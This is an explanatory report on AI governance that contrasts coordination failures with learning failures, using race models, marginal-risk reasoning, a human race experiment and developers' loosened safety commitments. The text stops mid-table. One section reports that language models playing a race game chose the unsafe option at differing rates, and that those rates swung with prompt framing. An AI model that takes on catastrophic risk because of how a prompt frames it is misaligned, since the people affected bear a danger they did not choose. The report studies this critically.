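# Coordination Failures and Learning Failures in the Governance of Advanced AI

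## What counts as a coordination failure and what counts as a learning failure

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, company policies and oversight bodies that people use to try to steer the development of artificial intelligence and limit its harm. Much of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Many researchers, officials and executives think that current governance leaves too much risk, and they give two main explanations. The first is a coordination failure, in which companies and governments see the danger but cannot hold back unless they can count on their rivals to do the same. The second is a learning failure, in which they have not found out how large the danger is, or do not agree about it. People easily confuse the two because both can lead to the same behaviour.

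### One decision, four explanations

Suppose two frontier developers each have a new model ready, and both choose to release immediately rather than delay six months for safety testing.

The numbers in this example are invented. Releasing now earns a firm an extra $100 million. An untested model has a one in five chance of failing badly, for example by helping someone carry out a large cyberattack. If either firm's model fails, customers leave both firms. Six months of testing would remove the danger. At least four explanations fit what happened.

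- The fear version. Both firms know that the chance is one in five, and each knows that the other knows. A failure would cost each firm $400 million, so every untested release costs each of them $80 million on average. Both would do better if both waited, but neither has any hold on the other, and each expects the other to go ahead.
- The misjudgment version. Both firms put the chance at one in a hundred. A failure would cost each of them $600 million, so an untested release really costs the firm that makes it $120 million on average, which is more than it earns. A firm that knew this would wait whatever its rival did.
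- The mixed version. Both firms again believe in one in a hundred, but a failure would cost each of them $400 million, as in the fear version.
- The spillover version. Both firms know the true chance. One of them, however, has contracts that cap its own loss at $50 million, while its rival would lose $400 million and the public a great deal more. The protected firm expects to come out $80 million ahead if both release, and it prefers that to a world where both wait. Its rival then releases as well, since waiting alone would leave it with the risk and without the sales.

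An outsider who saw only the two launch dates could not tell which story was true.

### Two tests

A coordination failure is an outcome that all parties would agree to avoid but reach anyway because none can rely on or bind the others. A learning failure is an outcome that the parties reach because they lack, hide, misread or dispute the evidence about a risk. Two thought experiments help to tell them apart. The agreement test is whether the parties would behave differently if they could make binding agreements but their beliefs stayed the same. The information test is whether they would behave differently if they shared an accurate estimate of the risk but their ability to bind one another stayed the same.

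| Version | Binding agreement alone | Accurate shared estimate alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Both delay | No change | Both delay |
| Misjudgment | No change | Both delay | Both delay |
| Mixed | No change | No change | Both delay |
| Spillover | No change | No change | No change |

Binding agreements don't help in the misjudgment and mixed versions because neither firm wants one. Each firm believes the risk is one in a hundred, so it expects to earn about $90 million if both release and sees a contract to delay as giving up that money. An accurate risk estimate is enough to resolve the misjudgment version, but in the mixed version both firms would still release after learning the true risk.

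The last column matters because a "no" on both tests can mean either that the parties need both remedies at once or that one of them prefers things as they are. In the spillover version, the protected firm would demand at least $80 million to wait and its rival would pay at most $60 million, so even side payments between them cannot produce a bargain. A bargain becomes possible only if the people who bear the rest of the risk can join the negotiation. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue more generally in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that when mutual restraint creates more total value but leaves one party worse off, cooperation is more likely if the parties can redistribute the gains. If they can't, restraint has to come from a law or a liability rule.

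In the information test, "shared" can mean that both firms have the information, or that each also knows the other has it. Suppose each firm knows the risk but thinks its rival does not. Telling them both the truth in the same room would teach neither firm anything new about the model, but it may change what each expects the other to do. Askell and her co-authors consider this kind of common knowledge often critical to starting cooperation.

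Nobody can run either test on real companies, and the companies' own answers deserve some suspicion, because a firm that intends to release regardless can still say it would wait if the others did. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem*, points out that four of the people supposedly caught in the arms race themselves say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk, and she wonders what makes it so hard for them to coordinate.

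### The games behind the fear version

Game theorists describe situations like this by listing what each side gets from each combination of choices. The table below lists the results for the fear version in millions of dollars, with Firm A's result first in each cell.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Firm B delays | Firm B releases |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A delays | 0, 0 | −80, +20 |
| Firm A releases | +20, −80 | −60, −60 |

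If B delays, A does better by releasing (20 against 0). If B releases, A still does better by releasing (−60 against −80). The same holds for B, so both release, and each loses $60 million that it would have kept if both had delayed. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

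Suppose the other numbers stay the same, but buyers distrust a firm that skips testing when its only rival visibly tests, so releasing alone brings in $60 million instead of $100 million.

| Stag Hunt | Firm B delays | Firm B releases |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A delays | 0, 0 | −80, −20 |
| Firm A releases | −20, −80 | −60, −60 |

A firm now prefers to wait if it is sure its rival will wait, but it still prefers to release if it expects its rival to release. This game is called a Stag Hunt, after the story of hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt that the others will hold their positions. The game has two stable outcomes, one in which both firms wait and one in which both release, and both firms prefer the first.

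What the firms lack in the Stag Hunt is assurance, meaning good reason to believe that the others will keep to their part. How much of it they need is a matter of arithmetic. In the set-up that Askell and colleagues use, a player who gives probability *p* to the other's cooperation should cooperate when

*p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p*·*c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*,

where *a* is the payoff from mutual cooperation, *b* from cooperating alone, *c* from defecting against a cooperator and *d* from mutual defection. With the Stag Hunt numbers the condition comes to *p* > 1/2: each firm should wait if it thinks its rival more likely than not to wait. If someone covered $10 million of a lone waiter's losses, the bar would fall to one in three. With the Prisoner's Dilemma numbers no value of *p* is enough, because releasing is worth $20 million more at every level of trust. There the payoffs themselves have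 to change. A penalty of $30 million for breaking an agreement to delay would do it.

So binding agreements solve both games, but in different ways. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, argues that a treaty in a Stag Hunt does not strictly need enforcement once each side is sure the other will comply, and that the hard part is verification. Askell and colleagues write that any change in payoffs or trust that solves a Prisoner's Dilemma will also solve a Stag Hunt, but not the reverse. They also note that a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated between the same players can come to resemble a Stag Hunt, because a player who defects now can expect retaliation later. Developers release models every few months, so the one-shot table above is rather pessimistic about them.

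Some games have no dilemma. In a Deadlock, both sides defect and both prefer this to mutual cooperation. Each round in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is such a game, since two unsafe players get 2 points each and two safe players get 1 each. Mutual safety is better only because unsafe players build up risk over many rounds. The firms in the mixed version mistake a Prisoner's Dilemma for a Deadlock, because the size of the risk helps determine which game people are playing.

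### Harm to others and benefits to others

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who did not choose it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. A brake failure could have injured pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in the purchase. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing such harm because they do not pay for most of it.

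Every version of the two-firm case contains an externality, since each release puts the other firm's money at risk. In the spillover version, one firm escapes most of the damage, and much of it falls on people outside the industry. A race can start without harm to outsiders. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and the firms give no weight to anyone else's losses. Depending on the danger, racing can be the only stable outcome, restraint can be the only stable outcome, or both can be stable.

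A public good benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, so it tends to be in short supply. Suppose a testing method costs $150 million to develop and would save each of the two firms $100 million. They would gain by developing it together, but neither will pay for it alone, and each would like the other to pay. The problem would be smaller if the inventor could keep the method from those who do not pay. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021), a summary of a paper de Neufville wrote with Seth Baum, lists among the main questions to ask about any such problem whether someone can restrict the good to particular users and whether one person's use of it leaves less for others.

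### Two words that cause trouble

"Coordination" has a narrow meaning and a broad one. de Neufville uses "coordination problem" only for cases where individual and collective interests mostly align, such as building a common technical platform, and treats competitive races as different. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theoretic test scenarios for AI models, likewise classifies standard-setting as coordination, the adoption of safe practices as a Stag Hunt, and capability races as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Writers who follow this usage often call the last of these a cooperation problem. The narrow sense usefully separates cases that need only a signal from those that need a sanction.

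Most writing on AI policy uses "coordination failure" more loosely, to cover both Prisoner's Dilemmas and Stag Hunts, and the rest of this report does the same. This broad sense is close to what Askell and colleagues call a collective action problem. An older definition of that term required defecting to be in each party's interest "regardless of what others do". Askell and colleagues loosened it to require only that defecting be in each party's interest given what that party expects the others to do.

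Even in the broad sense, a coordination failure requires that everyone involved prefer mutual restraint. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) includes this among its conditions for diagnosing coordination failures. It argues that the AI race meets the condition because no state knows in advance who will win, so all should prefer restraint to a gamble with certain risks. But this argument works only for a government that is both unsure of winning and convinced of the danger. Any other government may sincerely prefer to race.

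"Learning" here means what a whole set of institutions comes to know and act on, rather than what a single student or expert learns. If an engineer at one developer finds that a model behaves dangerously, but the result never reaches the executives who set the release date or the regulator who could stop it, the system has not learned. Askell and colleagues describe how buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, how regulators may be too strict or too lax for the same reason, and how an overconfident company can underspend on safety without ever deciding to. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the institutions that test models. It argues that because models adapt to the tests they are given, these institutions should keep revising the tests in light of that adaptation and of how the models perform after release.

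Uncertainty about what rivals are doing counts as a coordination problem. A firm that checks whether its competitor is really delaying gains assurance, but its estimate of the risk doesn't change. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, makes the same distinction in practical terms. It lists measures that help a government see and understand automated AI research separately from verification technology, which is meant to let parties who distrust each other make agreements.

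### Why the diagnosis matters

A coordination failure calls for enforcement, or at least for checks that make promises believable, while a learning failure calls for inquiry through tests, incident reports, and rules that officials can revise. The wrong remedy can do harm. An expert commission sent to the two firms in the fear version would spend months confirming what both already knew. A treaty imposed on the firms in the misjudgment version would bind them to a limit that was based on a guess and that neither firm believed in.

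The Prisoner's Dilemma is the harshest reading among those who see a coordination failure. Abraham, Kavner and Moon use it in the title of their report for the research organisation RAND, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a version driven by fear, with states in place of firms, in which Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) respond that the contest to build AI far beyond human ability is a "trust dilemma", which makes assurance the central issue. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the pro-racing view as a Prisoner's Dilemma and disputes it, arguing that racing is not in a country's own interest. *What if we just didn't build AGI* puts the case for a coordination failure in everyday terms,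 suggesting that everyone might privately agree that the race is madness while nobody wants to be the one urging caution. The writer Matthew Barnett rejects this because he thinks people really do disagree about the risks and benefits.

The learning view is most common among scholars of regulation. Examples include Gasser and colleagues' work on testing and The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), which bases regulation on humility and learning and treats revising rules as a normal part of governing a technology that keeps changing.

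Some people hold both views. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, proposes a three-step plan. Anthropic will take one step alone, by giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as an employee. The other two steps, which would limit the pace of progress first among companies in democracies and then between governments, depend on what others do. Amodei, who is an interested party, is in effect answering "yes" to the agreement test. But much of his case for slowing down is about learning. He thinks developers can learn a great deal from today's models about what goes wrong, and that they need time to study them.

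A few writers doubt that either diagnosis identifies the underlying problem. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, rejects the coordination model for relations between states and blames national interests and governments' very different beliefs about how much AI matters. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* argues that the tragedy is that those best placed to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so.

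## How competition leads informed actors to take too much risk

In the fear version of the two-firm case, both firms knew the risk and released anyway, but they could only choose whether to release or delay. Real developers also choose how careful to be, and they differ in skill and in what they know about each other. A mathematical model from 2013 adds these features and still assumes that everyone's beliefs about the risk are accurate.

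### A race in which every team knows the odds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI.

1. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
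3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The highest score wins.
4. Only the winner's safety level matters after that. With probability *s* its AI works, and with probability 1 − *s* it causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

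Suppose five teams compete with µ = 2 and *e* = 1, and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. This assumption has some basis, since nobody knew in 2013 how hard AI would be to build. All five start at full safety. If one team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point. Winning is worth 1 more than losing, so the expected gain is 0.005. The change also adds a 1% chance of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in five, so the expected loss is 0.002. Because the expected gain is larger, the team lowers its safety level.

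The other four teams make the same calculation. All five stop cutting safety at a level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. At that level, winning is worth so little that the gain from a further cut also comes to 0.002. In general, the teams settle at *s* = µ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or at full safety if that formula gives more than 1.

Each team's expected payoff was 0.2 at full safety (a one in five chance of a success worth 1) and is now 0.08, although no team has misjudged anything. A binding agreement on full safety would more than double that payoff. Giving the teams an accurate estimate of the danger would not change it, because they already have one.

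### Rivals, enmity and knowledge

The table gives the chance of disaster under other conditions, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with µ still at 2.

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

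More teams usually mean more danger, because each team is then less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. But more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because the weak teams take the risks and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. At µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is about 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and so does a higher µ. When µ is close to zero, skill hardly matters and the teams take no precautions.

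Surprisingly, teams can take more risk when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1, with µ = 2 and *e* = 1. If neither team knows either number, both choose full safety and the stronger team wins without any risk. If each knows only its own capability, each sets its safety level at half that number, and the stronger team wins with a 25% chance of disaster. If both know both numbers, the stronger team can't keep its safety level at 0.75, because its rival could overtake it by dropping just below 0.35 and would prefer a 35% chance of success to certain defeat. The stronger team therefore cuts its safety level to 0.4, the point at which its rival would have to abandon every precaution to win, and the chance of disaster rises to 60%.

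Ignorance of capabilities is always safest in this model, but openness is not always the most dangerous condition. With two teams, µ = 0.5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know everyone's. Openness also helps in some cases in later models with other assumptions. The result concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities. All the teams know from the start how dangerous carelessness is, so the model gives no reason to keep people ignorant of that danger.

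The percentages are not forecasts. Each team chooses only once and cannot wait to learn more, which matters for the next result.

### When a close race is the safer one

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two rival states that learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a modest version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A state that waits until it has fully mastered the technology can use it without risk, but its rival may win in the meantime. Both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

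In the 2013 model, a leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts corners. In the model discussed here, a close race can be less risky, because a state that has caught up can get the same performance from a version it understands better. The dangerous case is a laggard that is bitterly hostile and fairly capable. It deploys early when its enmity, multiplied by the chance that its inferior technology will end the race, passes a threshold. The leader may then deploy early too, partly to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too far behind to have a chance, the laggard holds back and the risk rises only as it catches up.

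Safety research can also backfire. In one worked case, enmity is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one state leads. If each use of the most powerful version carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster, the two states can settle into not using it at all. If engineers reduce that chance to just under 17%, both states deploy it at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster rises. It falls again only if engineers make each use safer still. This effect depends on the states having held back before the improvement. When enmity is high, they are more likely to be using the dangerous version already, in which case making it safer lowers the overall chance of disaster.

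Stafford and colleagues focus on the least risky equilibrium, so real states could end up in a riskier one. Most factors in their model can raise or lower the risk, but higher enmity never lowers it. This result agrees with the 2013 model and depends less on modelling details than any other finding in this literature.

### Answering only for the increase

The teams in these models count all the danger that their own choices create. Developers sometimes count only the risk that their AI model adds to what others already impose, which people in the industry call marginal risk.

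Frontier safety policies are developers' published rules on which safeguards they will apply once their models reach stated levels of capability. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with such a policy in October 2025 referred to risk relative to competitors' models, some only by implication. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI's policy had a similar clause with more conditions. OpenAI would have to judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

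Sometimes the reasoning is right. If a terrorist can already get help from a poorly guarded model, guarding a second model of the same ability may achieve little. But Williams and colleagues point out that the reasoning holds only if the terrorist knows about the first model, can easily switch to it and would gain nothing from using both. The reasoning is much weaker for accidents. A model that gives bad health advice does more harm the more people use it, however many similar models exist.

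Developers can exceed a risk limit they all share even when each correctly calculates the risk that its own release adds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two developers would both refuse in advance to accept any model with more than a 5% chance per year of causing a disaster. The riskiest model on the market is at 2%. Developer A releases one at 3% and counts only the one point it added. B then releases a model at 4%, A releases one at 5%, and they continue in this way until B releases one at 8%. Each release added only one point, but both developers are now well past their shared limit. OpenAI's condition would prevent this if both developers adopted it and judged each other accurately, but a third developer without such a rule could still lead the others to lower their standards towards its own.

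*marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, makes the same complaint using the example of ten companies that each add 1% risk in a month and so add 10% together. A commenter's bleaker example shows why the incremental argument is so persuasive. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first to succeed has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of catastrophe is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two, and 89.3% with three, so the third developer adds less than three percentage points.

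Each of the three can claim to be the third and take responsibility only for the increase it admits to. Those increases total less than nine of the 89 points, so no one takes responsibility for the other 80.

This gap almost disappears when the risks are small. If three developers each carry an independent 1% risk, the total is just under 3%, and each developer adds nearly one percentage point. So the excuse is arithmetically strongest when the risks are largest. The post's author accepted the correction for large risks but replied that hardly anyone would want to take such a risk alone, which makes the situation more like a Stag Hunt than a Prisoner's Dilemma.

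### People and language models in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other player. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one in five chance of being the last. The winner took a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split it.

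Unsafe choices built up a risk that the winner would lose everything. For someone who chose Unsafe every time, that risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players saw their current risk on screen in each round, so ignorance of the odds is not a good explanation for their choices.

In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would each average 61 units in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. But a player who chose Unsafe just once against an opponent who always chose Safe would break the tie and win the whole prize, averaging about 99 units even in the 90% group.

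After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. The results supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players in the 90% group were no more careful than those in the 60% group, and a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, did not predict Unsafe play.

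The findings about rivalry come from analyses that the researchers designed afterwards. The clearest finding is that players tended to copy their opponents. An opponent's Unsafe move roughly doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round, although the estimate fell by more than half, to the edge of statistical significance, in an analysis that gave each pair its own baseline. The result in the paper's title is weaker than it sounds. After both players chose Safe, being a step ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was significant only in the analysis that also accounted for first-round choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

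A more basic limit is that every participant had a rival. Without a group that played alone, the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. The human players had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time over the first five rounds. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Most models also kept to a narrow style of play, while the human players varied widely. The researchers also varied the prompt for some of the models, and describing the company's executive as very bold instead of very cautious raised those models' Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points.

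These rates are hard to interpret because a low Unsafe rate could reflect caution, the wording of the prompt, or a failure to follow the game. The researchers checked comprehension in a separate small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Unsafe play did not rise steadily across races with three, four and five players, but the payoffs changed with the number of players, so this is not a fair test of the 2013 prediction about races with more players.

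The human experiment shows that people in a race will often take a risk to themselves that they can see. It does not measure how often a company would. The players were strangers who had a few pounds at stake and could not talk to each other, whereas a developer can negotiate with its rivals and has lawyers, regulators, customers and employees who may object. The game is probably too pessimistic for these reasons, but it is also too optimistic in that nobody outside the race could get hurt.

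### What developers have done under pressure

Outsiders rarely know how long a developer planned to test a model, so they can seldom tell whether a rival's launch cut the testing short. Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 is clearer about promises that companies loosened.

Anthropic is the main example. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped the pledge to pause, and that one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could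 slow down alone unless regulators acted.

This is close to what the race models predict, because a developer that says it understands the danger gave up a safeguard and named its rivals as a reason. But this explanation comes from the company itself, and competition was only part of its reasoning. The change also doesn't show that any particular model received less testing.

A 2026 Google release shows how hard it is to tell whether competition has led a developer to skip safety tests. Google launched an upgrade to its reasoning system, Deep Think, that scored 84.6% on a test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Under its policy, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. A spokesperson told Model Republic, for its article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, that the evaluations of the older model applied, and later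 added that Google had carried out more. A week after the launch, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its risks. This suggested that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on the newer model. The late model card does not prove that Google skipped any tests, or that competition was the reason if it did.

Competition can also raise standards. Williams and colleagues list commercial reasons for caution, including customers' trust and a head start on future regulation. Anthropic has cited its safety policy as an example of a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice leads others to follow. But *Don't rely on a race to the top* notes that Meta's policy came 17 months after Anthropic's. Customers can also reward only the care they can see, and they can't easily tell how long a private test lasted.

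### How much a developer can lose

A developer that caused a catastrophe would probably destroy itself, so self-interest makes it careful to some extent. In the 2013 model, a disaster leaves every team with nothing, so the teams choose full safety when neglecting safety gains them little. In the human experiment, players facing a maximum risk of 60% chose Unsafe eight percentage points less often than those facing 10%.

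But racers can bear the entire loss and still race, as they do in the 2013 model and in Fudenberg and Koh's. Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern when a disaster harms only the state that deployed the technology. As a historical example of mainly private harm, they cite the aviation accidents that killed more than 15,000 people on American soil during the Second World War, while the US military was moving rapidly from biplanes to jets.

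Developers don't bear the entire loss, either, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company worth $500 billion can gain $10 billion by rushing a release, and that a catastrophe would wipe out the company and do $10 trillion of damage to everyone else. The company breaks even if rushing adds a 2% chance of catastrophe, because 2% of $500 billion is $10 billion. For society as a whole, the break-even point is about 0.1%. A well-informed company that considered only its own interests would accept any risk between 0.1% and 2%, even though society as a whole would be worse off on average.

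That gap exists even without a rival, but competition widens it. If waiting meant the company would lose the market to a competitor, at a cost of $100 billion, it would accept a risk of up to 20%. Society's break-even point would hardly move, because most of that money would only pass from one company to another. If the companies agreed to slow down together, the risk they would accept could fall back to 2%, but they would have no reason of their own to reduce it to society's 0.1%.

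Executives would die in a catastrophe that killed everyone, so they have much more at stake than their company's value. Fear for their lives may restrain them, but less so if they expect a rival to take the same gamble anyway, because holding back would then do little to protect them.

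## How beliefs about the danger change the strategic problem

The teams in the 2013 race model all know the odds of disaster. Real governments and developers have to estimate them, and their estimates help determine which game they are playing. Two governments that both put the risk at 1% may be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but if both raised their estimate to 15%, they may be in a Stag Hunt, even with their goals and their distrust of each other unchanged.

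### The level of risk at which a pause can hold

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, whose author teaches philosophy, works out where one game turns into the other. Two sides each choose whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, or to pause. If neither builds, each gets 0. A side that wins the race and keeps control of its AI gains *W*, and the other side loses the same amount. The winner has a chance *p* of losing control, which costs each side *D*. If both build, each is equally likely to win. One side's expected results are then:

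- 0 if both pause
- (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* if it builds alone
- −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* if it pauses while the other builds
- −*pD* if both build, because its chances of gaining and losing *W* cancel out.

Building alone beats a mutual pause only if (1 − *p*)*W* > *pD*, or equivalently *p* < *W*/(*W* + *D*). The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma below that threshold and a Stag Hunt above it. A side that expects the other to build will also build at every level of risk, because pausing alone would lower its payoff by a further (1 − *p*)*W*.

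So the threshold depends only on how bad disaster is compared with how good winning is. It is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who wrote that deterrence fails unless the risk is "well north of 50%". In this model, the threshold reaches 50% only if losing control of a superintelligence is no worse than winning is good.

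The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, so the philosopher is right that fear of losing never turns a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. But the fear still matters, because it raises how confident each side must be that the other will pause. By the same arithmetic as in the two-firm case, a side should pause only if it thinks the chance that the other will pause is above (1 − *p*)*W*/(*pD*). If *D* is nine times *W*, a side that puts the risk at exactly 10% would have to be certain that the other would pause. At 15% it would need to be 63% confident, and at 30% only 26%. If losing the race were five times as bad as winning is good, the 63% would rise to 84%. A pause that is stable in theory can therefore be very hard to reach when the risk is only just above the threshold.

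Commenters on the essay questioned whether disaster outweighs victory by so much. One pointed out that a leader who hopes superintelligence will defeat ageing may see winning as the difference between dying and living almost forever. For that leader, the threshold might be close to 50%. Two leaders who agree about the risk can therefore be in different games because they want different things, and no safety test would resolve that difference.

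Abraham and colleagues also find that international cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived downsides of advanced AI outweigh the advantage of getting it first, although countries may still choose to accelerate. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the beliefs that make a race attractive also make it extremely dangerous. For example, if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it could start a war between great powers.

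### When one side believes 15% and the other 1%

Suppose *W* is 10 and *D* is 90, so that the threshold is 10%. Side A puts the risk at 15% and side B at 1%. The table gives each side's expected results by its own estimate, with A's first.

| | B pauses | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −22, +9 |
| A builds | −5, −10.8 | −13.5, −0.9 |

B is not convinced that the race is a bad gamble, and it does better by building whether or not A builds. A is convinced, and would pause if it could count on B to pause too. But if A knows what B believes, it expects B to build, so A builds as well. The only stable outcome is that both build.

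A binding treaty would still work here, because B expects to lose 0.9 if both build and so also prefers a mutual pause. By the agreement test, this is a coordination failure even though the two estimates differ by a factor of 15. But B would refuse the treaty if it thought it had a 60% chance of winning the race, because it would then expect to gain about 1.1 if both build.

An accurate shared estimate would help only if the true risk is above the threshold, as A believes. If the risk is 15% and B comes to accept this, both sides are in a Stag Hunt and can pause once each is at least 63% confident that the other will pause. But A will keep building unless it learns that B has changed its mind. If the risk is 1%, the shared estimate puts both sides in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

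Most formal models leave out the case where rivals disagree about the danger. Abraham and colleagues, for instance, assume that both countries perceive the risks and benefits in the same way. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, come closer by letting each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. In their model, each of two firms would prefer to stop immediately if the other did, but learns that the other has stopped only after a delay. If the firms have little trust in each other, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping immediately and racing until disaster are both stable. With high trust, two rational firms almost never race forever. Fudenberg and Koh treat the rival that never stops as irrational, but a rival that is sincerely unworried about the danger would look the same to the other firm.

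The heads of two leading developers have described their position in much this way. Fudenberg and Koh report that an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

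### Whether a second racer adds to the danger

In the philosopher's model, a side that expects the other to build never has reason to pause, because the model assumes that only the winner's AI matters. The chance of disaster is therefore the same whether one side builds or both do. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) shows how much this result depends on that assumption. In the paper's example, two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems design better AI systems. A player gains 1 from its own attempt, and each attempt causes both players an expected loss of *r*.

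Suppose *r* is 1.5. If such attempts are either always fatal or never fatal, a second attempt adds no risk and the game is a Stag Hunt. If every attempt adds a further loss of 1.5, each player loses more than it gains by starting one, so neither will start one whatever the other does. When losses add up like this, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma at lower levels of risk, such as *r* = 0.75. At *r* = 0.25, both players are better off if both go ahead. Conitzer thinks the risks are probably somewhere between fully shared and fully separate.

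*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between two states in which a second racer adds risk. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A state that pauses wins less often, but its AI is safe if it does. "Pause" here means putting safety first, since a state that stopped completely could not win.

Suppose one of two states is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, if the leader pauses while the laggard races, the leader still wins 62% of the time and the overall chance of catastrophe is about 6%. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. The leader can therefore make itself safer by pausing alone, which is impossible in the philosopher's model.

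The states' choices depend on how bad losing control would be, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win. Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds". The ranges in the table come from their formulas for a race in which the winner takes everything and capability largely decides who wins.

| World | Stable outcome | Cost of losing control: equal rivals | Cost of losing control: one state far ahead |
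|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
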